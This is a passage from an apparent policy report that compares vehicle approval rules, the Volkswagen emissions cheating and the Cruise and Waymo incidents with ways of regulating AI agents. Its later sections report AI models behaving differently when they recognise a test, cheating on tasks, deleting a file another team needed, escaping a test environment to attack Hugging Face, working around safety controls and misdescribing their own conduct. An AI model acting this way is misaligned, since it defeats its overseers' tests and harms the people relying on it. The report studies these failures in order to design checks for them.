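The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Weather does not change the thresholds, so if a vehicle cannot brake this hard on ice, it must steer around the car or its operating domain must exclude ice. Below the threshold, the system may switch from avoiding the crash to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

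Other thresholds follow the same logic. In town, at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the system only has to reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The European Commission's 2026 amendment is stricter for valet parking, where the car must avoid every collision with anything on its path or cutting into it. This is reasonable because a car can stop in a few metres at parking speeds.

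The cut-in rule meets the first condition for a transferable requirement very well. Two engineers with the same measurements will agree on whether the van was required to avoid the crash, because once someone has chosen values for braking and reaction time, physics determines which crashes are avoidable. Manufacturers may depart from the listed values, but they must document their assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

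### Track, road and simulation

At approval, the authority must run or witness a minimum set of tests, except those that do not fit the vehicle's operating domain. On the track, the vehicle has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, including while the vehicle ahead swerves. It also encounters stationary cars, motorcycles and pedestrians, and obstacles such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle. The cut-in test, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, includes cases where the vehicle under test can avoid a collision and cases where it cannot. On public roads, testers check how the vehicle handles junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and instructions from police officers.

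Some of the tests penalise excessive caution. The vehicle may not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid, and testers check that it does not block the lane by stopping too often. An authority testing AI agents would need similar tests, because an agent that handles invoices could otherwise avoid wrong payments by refusing every invoice.

Simulation covers what is too dangerous or too rare to stage. The European Commission has the authority judge a simulator's credibility on five properties:

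- capability: what the simulator can do, and what risks come with relying on it
- accuracy: how closely it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits this domain and this assessment

Engineers run some manoeuvres on the track and in the simulator and compare the results. If the simulated shuttle stops in 14 metres and the real one in 16, the manufacturer must explain why the difference is tolerable for that test. The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, and be able to repeat a randomised run exactly. The authority's assessment produces an "envelope", the range of uses for which it will accept the simulator's results.

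It also matters whether the simulated world reacts. In open-loop testing, the system is run on a recording of real traffic, so the other cars behave the same way whatever the system does. In closed-loop testing, the other cars respond to the system. Testers can use a recording to check whether a shuttle detects a cyclist, but not to find out how the cyclist would have reacted if the shuttle had pulled out.

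### What the 2026 UN rules leave to judgement

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 involve far less calculation because they rely more on the safety case than on tests with a pass mark. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft global text by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft's general requirements are qualitative, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision, and it sets no quantitative performance requirements.

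The system must also drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this standard, including how they account for national differences. They may start from a reference driver, for instance by modelling a person with a given reaction time and working out which crashes that person would have avoided. They may instead start from specific behaviours, such as slowing before a blind junction. The guidance contains no presumption that either approach is better, and manufacturers may combine them.

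US carmakers supported adoption but objected to much of the text. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, told the US regulator that the competent-driver standard lacks objective criteria and a defined baseline. It said that requiring manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, without specifying how many scenarios are enough, creates "an infinite test space". It also asked whether an independent reviewer of a safety case may work for the manufacturer, what qualifications the reviewer needs, and who is responsible if an approved system later proves unsafe.

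The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but these are fair questions, and they would arise in the same form for AI agents. The Alliance proposes that regulators instead use the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard while research continues. This proposal is weaker because the EU defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle, so anyone applying the standard still has to measure how safely people drive.

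The Alliance also asserts that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth the UN text expects. If so, replacing fixed tests with safety cases shifts the difficulty from writing the rule to finding qualified staff for the authority. A technician can measure whether a van stopped in time, but it takes an experienced engineer to notice that an argument about hidden pedestrians doesn't cover those behind delivery vans. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which sets the legal text beside explanations and examples, should help examiners somewhat.

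FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, took a different line. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director welcomed the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework but not as "definitive validation" of the technology. The federation sees experience on the road as the true test. That is sensible, but it means releasing vehicles before anyone has direct proof that they are as safe as human drivers, though the numbers involved leave hardly any alternative.

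### Thirty million hours without a death

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to prove by driving alone that its system meets the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If deaths occur independently at a true rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% for a system that only just misses the criterion. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, λT must be at least about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

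With λ at 10⁻⁷, T is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle driving day and night. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, the EU's annual small-series cap, would need four and a half years to drive those hours at twelve hours a day. A single death would raise T to about 47 million hours.

Kalra and Paddock made this argument famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. At the time, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars running around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before release and would need other methods. The methods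 regulators have since adopted are largely scenario tests, simulation and safety cases.

Commercial robotaxis have now driven distances that looked unrealistic for a test fleet in 2016. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Because such crashes are rare, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported on its own safety page that it had driven 127 million miles to September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes of this severity.

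This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people where they operate, but weak evidence about deaths. Assuming an average of 20 miles per hour, 127 million miles is about 6.4 million hours, roughly a fifth of what the EU criterion would require. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal accidents over that distance, so even a record with no fatal accidents would prove little. Waymo also produced the analysis itself, the miles come from a few American cities with mild winters, and the company changed its software during that period. Engineers have not yet agreed on how to do such comparisons. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, which is meant to recommend practices for them, is still a working draft.

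Real driving has started to confirm the predictions in the safety cases about serious injuries, but an authority still has to rely mostly on the safety cases' arguments about deaths.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

AI researchers have borrowed the safety case directly. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) sets out how a developer could argue that an agent working inside an AI company will not steal sensitive data. The argument does not assume that the agent is trustworthy. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, builds a version of the agent that tries to steal the data in a test environment, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The developer must then show that the red team drew out the agent's full abilities, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that it has been cautious in predicting real-world safety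 from the test results.

This resembles how vehicle engineers simulate a fault in one unit to test whether the rest of the shuttle can handle it. Here the simulated fault is an agent working against its owner.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) covers danger that comes from the user. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, and the developer uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers would give up. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) assesses a model the company had released. It concludes that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe is very low but not negligible, based partly on evidence about the model's goals and partly on the safeguards around it.

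All three deal with severe harms. A building firm couldn't use them to find out whether an agent will pay the same bill twice, which is closer to what vehicle scenarios test. None includes a scenario-by-scenario comparison with people like the EU's, because nobody knows how often employees attempt the same harms.

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious damage, whatever anyone asks of it. To support that claim for computer security, a developer can switch off the model's safeguards and test whether it can break into a simulated company network that nobody is defending.

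Such a test measures capability, but not how often the model would attack a real company or whether an attack would succeed with safeguards on and defenders watching. In the language of vehicle rules, the simulation is fit for the purpose of measuring capability but not for estimating a rate of harm.

One success in such a test proves that a model can break into that network, but repeated failures do not prove that it never could, since better tools or more attempts might change the result. Once a model has succeeded, the developer of an agent built on it has to base the safety case on what restrains the agent. For the invoice agent from the previous section, those restraints are the gateway, the bank's credential and the overnight queue.

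### Scenarios for the invoice agent

The invoice agent has a written domain, so an examiner could derive scenarios from it much as for a shuttle.

| Kind of scenario | Shuttle | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | A cyclist rides ahead in the lane | A known supplier sends a bill that matches its purchase order |
| Critical | Low sun dazzles the camera as someone steps off the kerb | A supplier bills one delivery twice, under different invoice numbers |
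| Failure | A sensor stops working at a junction | The purchase-order database returns last month's records |

Some of these could have a threshold like the one for cut-ins, where the van must avoid a crash only when it is physically possible in the time available. An agent could be required to catch a double bill only when it has enough information, for example when both bills give the same purchase order and amount, and the agent could read the first before paying the second. If the supplier has changed the order number and split the amount, the agent would not automatically fail for missing the double bill. Two examiners would usually agree on whether a test case gives the agent enough information.

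No formula defines which mistakes count as avoidable, though, so a regulator would have to write separate rules for double billing, credit notes, missing deliveries and every other kind of mistake, probably with accountants' help. That is feasible for invoices, but for a general-purpose agent such as Dots, the regulator would have to decide what counts as avoidable in almost any office or household task.

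Simulation is easier for AI agents than for cars in one respect. An agent works in software, so a test copy of its mailbox, register and payment queue can be almost identical to the original, while no simulator exactly reproduces fog on a lens. The suppliers who answer the agent's emails are harder to copy. An examiner who replays old correspondence is doing open-loop testing, and cannot see what happens when the agent queries an invoice and the supplier replies angrily. A closed-loop test needs simulated suppliers, probably played by another language model. The examiner would then have to establish that these are as forgetful, impatient and occasionally dishonest as real suppliers, which is harder to measure than a car's stopping distance.

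### Hours, tasks and human clerks

A numerical criterion for agents needs a unit of exposure against which to count failures. The EU uses hours of operation for vehicles, where the choice of unit makes little difference because automated and human drivers cover similar distances in an hour. For agents, the choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose a clerk handles 20 invoices an hour and gets one in 500 wrong, while an agent handles 600 an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong. The agent makes one-twentieth as many mistakes per invoice as the clerk, but more mistakes per hour (0.06 compared with 0.04).

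Invoices are the natural unit for this agent. General-purpose agents have no such unit, because one task may be booking a dentist appointment and another a week of programming. Counting actions does not help much either, since reading a calendar and deleting it would each count as one.

Regulators also lack a baseline for human error. Police and hospitals record road deaths, so the Commission could derive its criterion from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Nobody collects comparable figures on how often human assistants send a confidential file to the wrong person. A regulator could commission a study of a narrow job, for instance one that gives 50 experienced clerks the same 2,000 invoices, some with planted errors, and records what they miss.

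Such a study would also help define "competent and careful". For driving, the phrase can be interpreted using licensing tests, traffic law and a long history of negligence cases, yet carmakers still find it too vague. An invoice clerk has accounting rules and office practice to go by. For open-ended work, it is unclear even which human the agent should be compared with. If a user asks Dots to settle a dispute with a landlord, the standard could be a helpful friend, a secretary or a solicitor, who would each behave quite differently.

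### 300,000 tasks without a failure

Suppose a regulator nevertheless settles on a criterion for the invoice agent, such as fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000 invoices. By the rule of three, the developer must process about 300,000 test invoices without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets it. The exact number is 299,572, the value of n at which (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ falls to 5%.

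The developer could do this before release. Many copies of the agent can work in parallel, and at an assumed ten cents per invoice the test would cost $30,000. The obstacle that Kalra and Paddock described for cars almost disappears for short, cheap tasks, but it remains for long ones. At an assumed $150 per task, 300,000 tasks would cost $45 million.

The result of the invoice test may not mean much, because the rule of three assumes independent trials, and trials of identical copies of one model are not independent. If one copy misreads a certain invoice layout, nearly all of them will. If the developer generates its 300,000 invoices from 300 layouts, a thousand of each, it has run closer to 300 trials of which layouts confuse the agent. A perfect score would then show only that the agent fails on fewer than one layout in 100, which is a thousand times weaker than the criterion.

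The test invoices must also resemble those that the agent will handle in use. An examiner who tests only invoices from large suppliers with tidy accounting software learns little about how the agent will handle a plasterer's photos of handwritten bills. If the checking process catches only half of all wrong payments, the developer needs 600,000 invoices with no detected errors to support the same conclusion. The calculation applies only to the version tested, and only if that version behaves the same way in use, which it may not if it can tell when it is being examined.

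The calculation doesn't work against an attacker. A failure rate describes how often something goes wrong when cases arrive more or less at random, but a fraudster looks for one invoice that works and then sends it to every firm that uses the same service. An agent with a true failure rate of one in a million could therefore be defrauded thousands of times in a morning. For attacks, a red team's estimate of the effort needed to get past the safeguards is more informative than any number of test runs without a failure.

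Shared mistakes matter even without an attacker. If 5,000 firms employ clerks who occasionally misread a new tax form, the errors are scattered and somebody usually notices early. If all 5,000 use the same agent, they may all pay the wrong amount on the day the form appears. Besides a failure rate for each invoice, an authority would therefore need a limit on how much damage all copies can do together before someone intervenes.

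## Systems that behave differently when tested

Test results are useful only if a system behaves the same way in use as in the test. In 2015, US regulators established that Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. Some of the cars had been on the road for about six years by then.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the United States, carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles, including the brakes. But they need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every car they sell, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator. In this respect, the emissions rules resemble type approval. The process centered on a laboratory test in which the car drove on rollers through a fixed, published pattern of speeds.

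Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected when a car was undergoing this test and turned the emissions controls fully on only then, as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard. Yacobucci (2015), in a note for the US Congress, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and puts the number of affected cars in the United States at nearly half a million.

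The discovery began outside the approval system, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars' emissions on the road in 2014. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, emissions were high both in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust-cleaning technology, so a fault in one kind of hardware could not explain them. The regulators investigated, Volkswagen admitted installing the software, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

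The laboratory had measured the exhaust accurately, but it was a mistake to assume that the result also held for other kinds of driving. Seiniger's paper *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, explains why this assumption used to be safer. In a mechanical system, a harder test usually gives a worse result, so a part that passes the hardest test will pass easier ones. Software, however, can do well in the hardest test and badly in an easy one.

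Seiniger also observes that only some of the carmakers in the emissions scandal broke the rules, while others had merely optimised their cars for the test. A fixed, published test encourages such optimisation even among honest engineers, because they know exactly the conditions under which their cars will be tested.

### How regulators changed the tests

Soon after the notice, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding checks for such software to its tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. From September 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads, using portable instruments, as well as a laboratory test. The road limit for nitrogen oxides was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, so cars could still legally emit more on the road than in the laboratory, though the gap was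 far smaller than Volkswagen's.

The old EU law made it hard for one member state to challenge an approval that another had granted. Regulation 2018/858 lets market surveillance authorities in any member state, and the European Commission's research centre, test vehicles already on sale. The Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

These powers make it practical to vary the tests. If a regulation requires braking "from any speed", the organisation testing the vehicle for approval could choose the easiest speeds. Seiniger argues that choosing easy speeds is much riskier for the manufacturer when authorities in other countries may later test at different ones.

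UN Regulation 131, on automatic emergency braking for lorries and coaches, sets a requirement for the whole range of speeds instead of a few test points. On a dry, flat road, the heaviest vehicles must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at closing speeds of up to 70 km/h. At 80 km/h they may hit it, but at no more than 28 km/h. The testing organisation always runs a few standard tests and may add others anywhere in the range.

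Outside the listed conditions, for instance on a wet road, the system "shall not deactivate or unreasonably switch the control strategy". Seiniger proposes a way to check this. The highest closing speed at which a lorry can avoid a collision is roughly

v = 2μg(T − t/2)

Here μ is the grip of the road, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the time to collision when braking starts, and t is the time the brakes take to reach full force. If T and t stay the same, v is proportional to grip. A lorry that avoids a collision at 70 km/h on a dry road should therefore avoid one at 35 km/h on a surface with half the grip. If it manages only 20 km/h, it is probably braking later than it did on the dry road, and the manufacturer has to justify that.

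On-road measurement has the best evidence, since it exposed Volkswagen's cheating after years of laboratory tests had missed it. The case for the other changes rests more on reasoning than on results. In 2023 Seiniger wrote that it was not yet fully clear how market surveillance would work in practice, or how authorities would verify compliance with the rule against switching strategy.

### AI models that recognise a test

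AI developers often test a model by placing it in an invented situation and watching what it does. Some models recognise that the situation is a test. A model may write this down, or the recognition may be detectable only in its internal activity.

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognized when it was being tested, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in a few words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, reports such signs in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated safety audits, with another 9.4% ambiguous. In most of the 7.6%, the model wrote nothing about a test. For example, when a simulated customer tried to buy enriched uranium, the model refused and reasoned in writing about nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, while the tool's descriptions of its internal activity referred to a safety evaluation.

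For comparison, Anthropic applied the same tool to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found signs of test recognition in seven, or roughly 0.3%. So the tool was not flagging turns indiscriminately, although the company warns that false alarms may be more common in higher-stakes real work.

By November the company was reporting a different measure. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge model scored whole audit transcripts from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that recognising the test was linked to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% can't be compared with the 7.6%, which counts single turns and requires no link to a choice.

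The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how recognising a test changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether the model behaved better or worse. The criticism is fair, because an authority could accept a model that recognises every test, provided it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with being tested or monitored, then reran the audits. Misbehaviour rose moderately, with the largest increase in helping users with harmful requests and only a slight increase in deception. Suppressing unrelated patterns had smaller effects or none that the company could distinguish from chance. The original audits had therefore probably made the model look somewhat better than it was, though even with suppression it misbehaved less than the company's previous models.

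*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a bigger effect, which outside testers found with a simpler experiment. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. The models were also told about the test, which is different from working it out for themselves.

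A model that treats its work as graded may also change only how it presents that work. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, the model showed hidden signs of treating the work as graded in about 24% of episodes in risky coding exercises during training. The summary reports that this affected the model's wording, for example through extra hedging, but not its code.

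### Cheating on a task

Recognising a test is different from cheating on one. The security company Gray Swan measures cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results launched in December 2026. Its researchers give agents ordinary tasks and count how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the range, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

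Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent could do this without suspecting that it was being tested.

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that.

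A low cheating rate on the tracker could mean that a model rarely cheats anywhere, or that it behaves well only when it notices it is being tempted. In the experiments that peralice describes, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the scenarios built to tempt it, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that the testers had not designed as a trap.

Systems can also behave worse when they know they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that they had been looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. They evidently knew they were being scored, which gave them a reason to cheat.

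The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reviewed cybersecurity tests of five AI models and found cheating in all five. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026). The institute used another AI model to search the test records and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

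Asking the models does not settle whether they behaved properly. When the institute's researchers asked about their conduct afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

People at Volkswagen decided to deceive the regulator, and engineers wrote software to do it. American law already banned such software as a "defeat device". Once investigators found the software, they could identify the company that installed it and hold that company responsible.

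An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. During training, developers give the model many tasks, score the results and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If careful work raises scores more in situations that look graded, the model may learn to take more care in those situations. No engineer has to write an instruction for this, so an inspector would not find one in the code.

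The developer may even want its model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. As cheema points out, Anthropic asks for this in its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act. If Fable 5.2 does cheat less when told about a benchmark, it does so despite that instruction.

A ban on building test detectors would therefore miss most of the problem. The rule in Regulation 131 is a better model because it prohibits an unreasonable change in behaviour, whoever or whatever caused it. An equivalent rule for AI agents would limit how much an agent's error rate may differ between a task that looks like a test and the same task without signs of testing. The authority could refuse approval without proving that anyone meant to deceive it, just as vehicle authorities can refuse a car whose brakes are weak by accident. It could reserve fines for developers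 who knew about a gap and hid it.

Such a rule is easy to specify, but the number of runs needed to check it depends on how often the agent fails. With the usual statistical conventions (5% significance and 80% power), about 30 runs of each version would be enough to distinguish a rate of 34% from one of 7%. To distinguish 2% from 1%, an examiner needs about 2,300 runs of each. For an invoice agent that makes one mistake in 10,000, the examiner needs hundreds of thousands.

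### Checks the system cannot prepare for

An authority could test an agent without announcing it. To test the invoice agent, an examiner might subscribe to the service under an ordinary firm's name and send it a month of realistic bills, including a few duplicates. The authority would publish the requirement, so developers know what they must achieve, but keep the bills secret. Gray Swan already keeps its test items private so they do not end up in training data.

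This should work well for routine mistakes, because a duplicate bill looks the same whether a plasterer or an examiner sent it, but it is less promising for rare and serious situations. Anthropic found especially high rates of hidden recognition that the model was being tested when a scenario threatened it with shutdown, gave it great autonomy in a high-stakes setting, or let it come across something unethical or dangerous. These situations are rare in ordinary office work, so a staged one is likely to stand out, and an examiner can hardly arrange a real one.

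Sampling real work avoids the problem of staging and is the closest equivalent to measuring exhaust on the road. Suppose the invoice agent made one mistake per 10,000 invoices in its approval test but makes 40 times as many in use, the same ratio as in Volkswagen's worst case. An accountant who rechecks 1,000 real payments should find about four mistakes, and has only a 2% chance of finding none. If the agent makes only twice as many mistakes in use as in the test, the same sample will probably contain none.

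Developers already do some sampling of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found it working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. That is reassuring, but the figure includes only what the monitoring caught. Anthropic also rates the model among its best at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. For an authority, the larger drawback is that sampling finds a problem only after release, so it belongs with the monitoring duties that follow approval and cannot replace a test beforehand.

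Examining a model's internal activity is the only remedy that could work before release even if the model recognises every test. An authority could choose the scenarios and have the developer run them twice, once normally and once with the internal signs of recognition suppressed. If the model misbehaved more in the second run, the authority would know that the first had understated its misbehaviour, and roughly by how much.

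An authority could not yet base an approval on this method alone. Anthropic's two ways of detecting test recognition inside Mythos Preview agreed only weakly. Anthropic also had to keep the suppression mild, because stronger settings made the model's output degenerate. If misbehaviour did not rise under suppression, the model might be consistent, or the developer might have suppressed the wrong pattern. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model controls, so the authority would need a legal right to have the experiment done and to watch it.

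## Stopping safely

Testing will never cover every situation that arises in use, so vehicle rules also require a safe response, nearly always stopping, when the system cannot continue driving. Engineers call the process of coming to a safe stop the "minimal risk manoeuvre" and the resulting stable, stopped state the "minimal risk condition".

### What makes a driverless vehicle stop

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a driverless vehicle must carry out this manoeuvre when it reaches a boundary of its operational design domain, when a failure prevents it from driving, or after a collision. Passengers must also be able to request it. A fault that does not significantly affect the system's performance, such as the loss of one of several overlapping cameras, requires a safe response but not necessarily a stop.

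The vehicle slows to a standstill in "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road layout. The system should aim to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s², except after a severe failure. That is gentler than the 6 m/s² that the Commission assumes for emergency braking with belted passengers. At 4.0 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 24 metres and three and a half seconds. If the fault is in the brakes or steering, the system has to plan the stop around the braking and steering performance that remains.

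The vehicle may leave the stopped state only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An operator, on board or remote, may ask the stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but the system still does the driving. A remote operator must have camera views of the vehicle's interior and surroundings, and passengers must be able to call the operator and to get out.

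For valet parking, the European Commission's 2026 amendment also requires the car to go straight to the stopped state if it detects misuse or damage to itself. Testers check that someone standing outside the car can override the system or switch it off.

### Ten seconds to take over

A car with a driver can signal the driver to take over before it stops. UN Regulation 157, the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, calls this signal a transition demand and sets its timing. The car keeps driving while it waits and may slow down, but it should not normally stop. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still has not responded, the car starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the transition demand began.

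At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds it waits for the driver to take over. Braking to a stop at 4.0 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the car does not slow down while it waits, it must therefore alert the driver more than half a kilometre before the motorway exit where its route ends. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe.

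The car stops on the hard shoulder if it is capable of changing lanes and can do so safely, and otherwise in its own lane. The system then switches itself off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

Regulation 157 also sets time limits for checking that the driver is available. The car signals the driver to take over once the driver has been out of the seat for more than a second. If it cannot confirm that the driver is available, it gives a separate warning for up to 15 seconds before the takeover request. Any film on the car's own screen stops when the request starts. These checks establish that the driver is present and awake, but the driver still has only seconds to work out what is happening on the road. The motoring federation FIA wants the role of this "fallback user" to be clear, and opposes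 shifting responsibility to the user while the system is driving.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of the older "minimal risk condition". The newer term is more accurate for a car parked across a motorway lane, which is not at minimal risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that drafters were still replacing leftover uses of the older term in May.

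According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of proposed guidance, the new rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) covers the manoeuvre in more detail, classifying the types of stop and setting minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

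The freedom over location leaves a gap in reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, points out that manufacturers need not report when a vehicle reaches the required condition in an unsafe place, and that the rules do not define an unsafe place. Conflicts with other traffic on the way to a successful stop do not by themselves require a report either.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between an "attainable" and an "expected" condition. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given all its constraints, including the limits of its own driving system. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the driving system's limits. Suppose a shuttle's steering software crashes and the shuttle stops on a level crossing. That may be the best it could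 attain, but its wheels and motor still worked, so it should have cleared the crossing first. The expected condition is the better standard for an authority to apply, because otherwise a manufacturer could excuse a dangerous stop by blaming its own weak software.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

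The taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

There were good reasons to program the car to pull over. City officials had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped in the street and blocked traffic, including fire engines, and clearing the lane is usually better after a minor collision. The manoeuvre was dangerous because the software had misidentified what had just happened.

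The European Commission's wording might not have prevented it. After a collision, the system must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the safest possible place. It must not resume normal operation until checks confirm that doing so is safe, but pulling over is arguably not normal operation. The regulation also gives the highest priority to protecting human life, but that helps little if the system has not recognised that someone is under the car. A better rule after a collision would be to stay put unless there is positive evidence that moving is safe.

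Cruise then made its position much worse by not telling regulators directly about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that managers knew about it before they met regulators the day after the crash. The managers played a video of the crash and left the regulators to notice the dragging themselves. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise's initial written reports to NHTSA, the federal regulator, also omitted the dragging.

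California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions. The California Public Utilities Commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

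All three penalties, about $2.1 million together, were for what Cruise told the authorities or failed to tell them, not for the manoeuvre. The suspension cost the company far more than the fines, and an authority can suspend a product only if the product needs permission to operate.

### The San Francisco power cut

Cruise's car did harm by moving after it had stopped, and two years later Waymo's cars caused trouble in the same city by staying stopped.

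On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). A little after seven that evening, Waymo said it had suspended its service (Mission Local, 2025). The fleet was back on the roads the next day.

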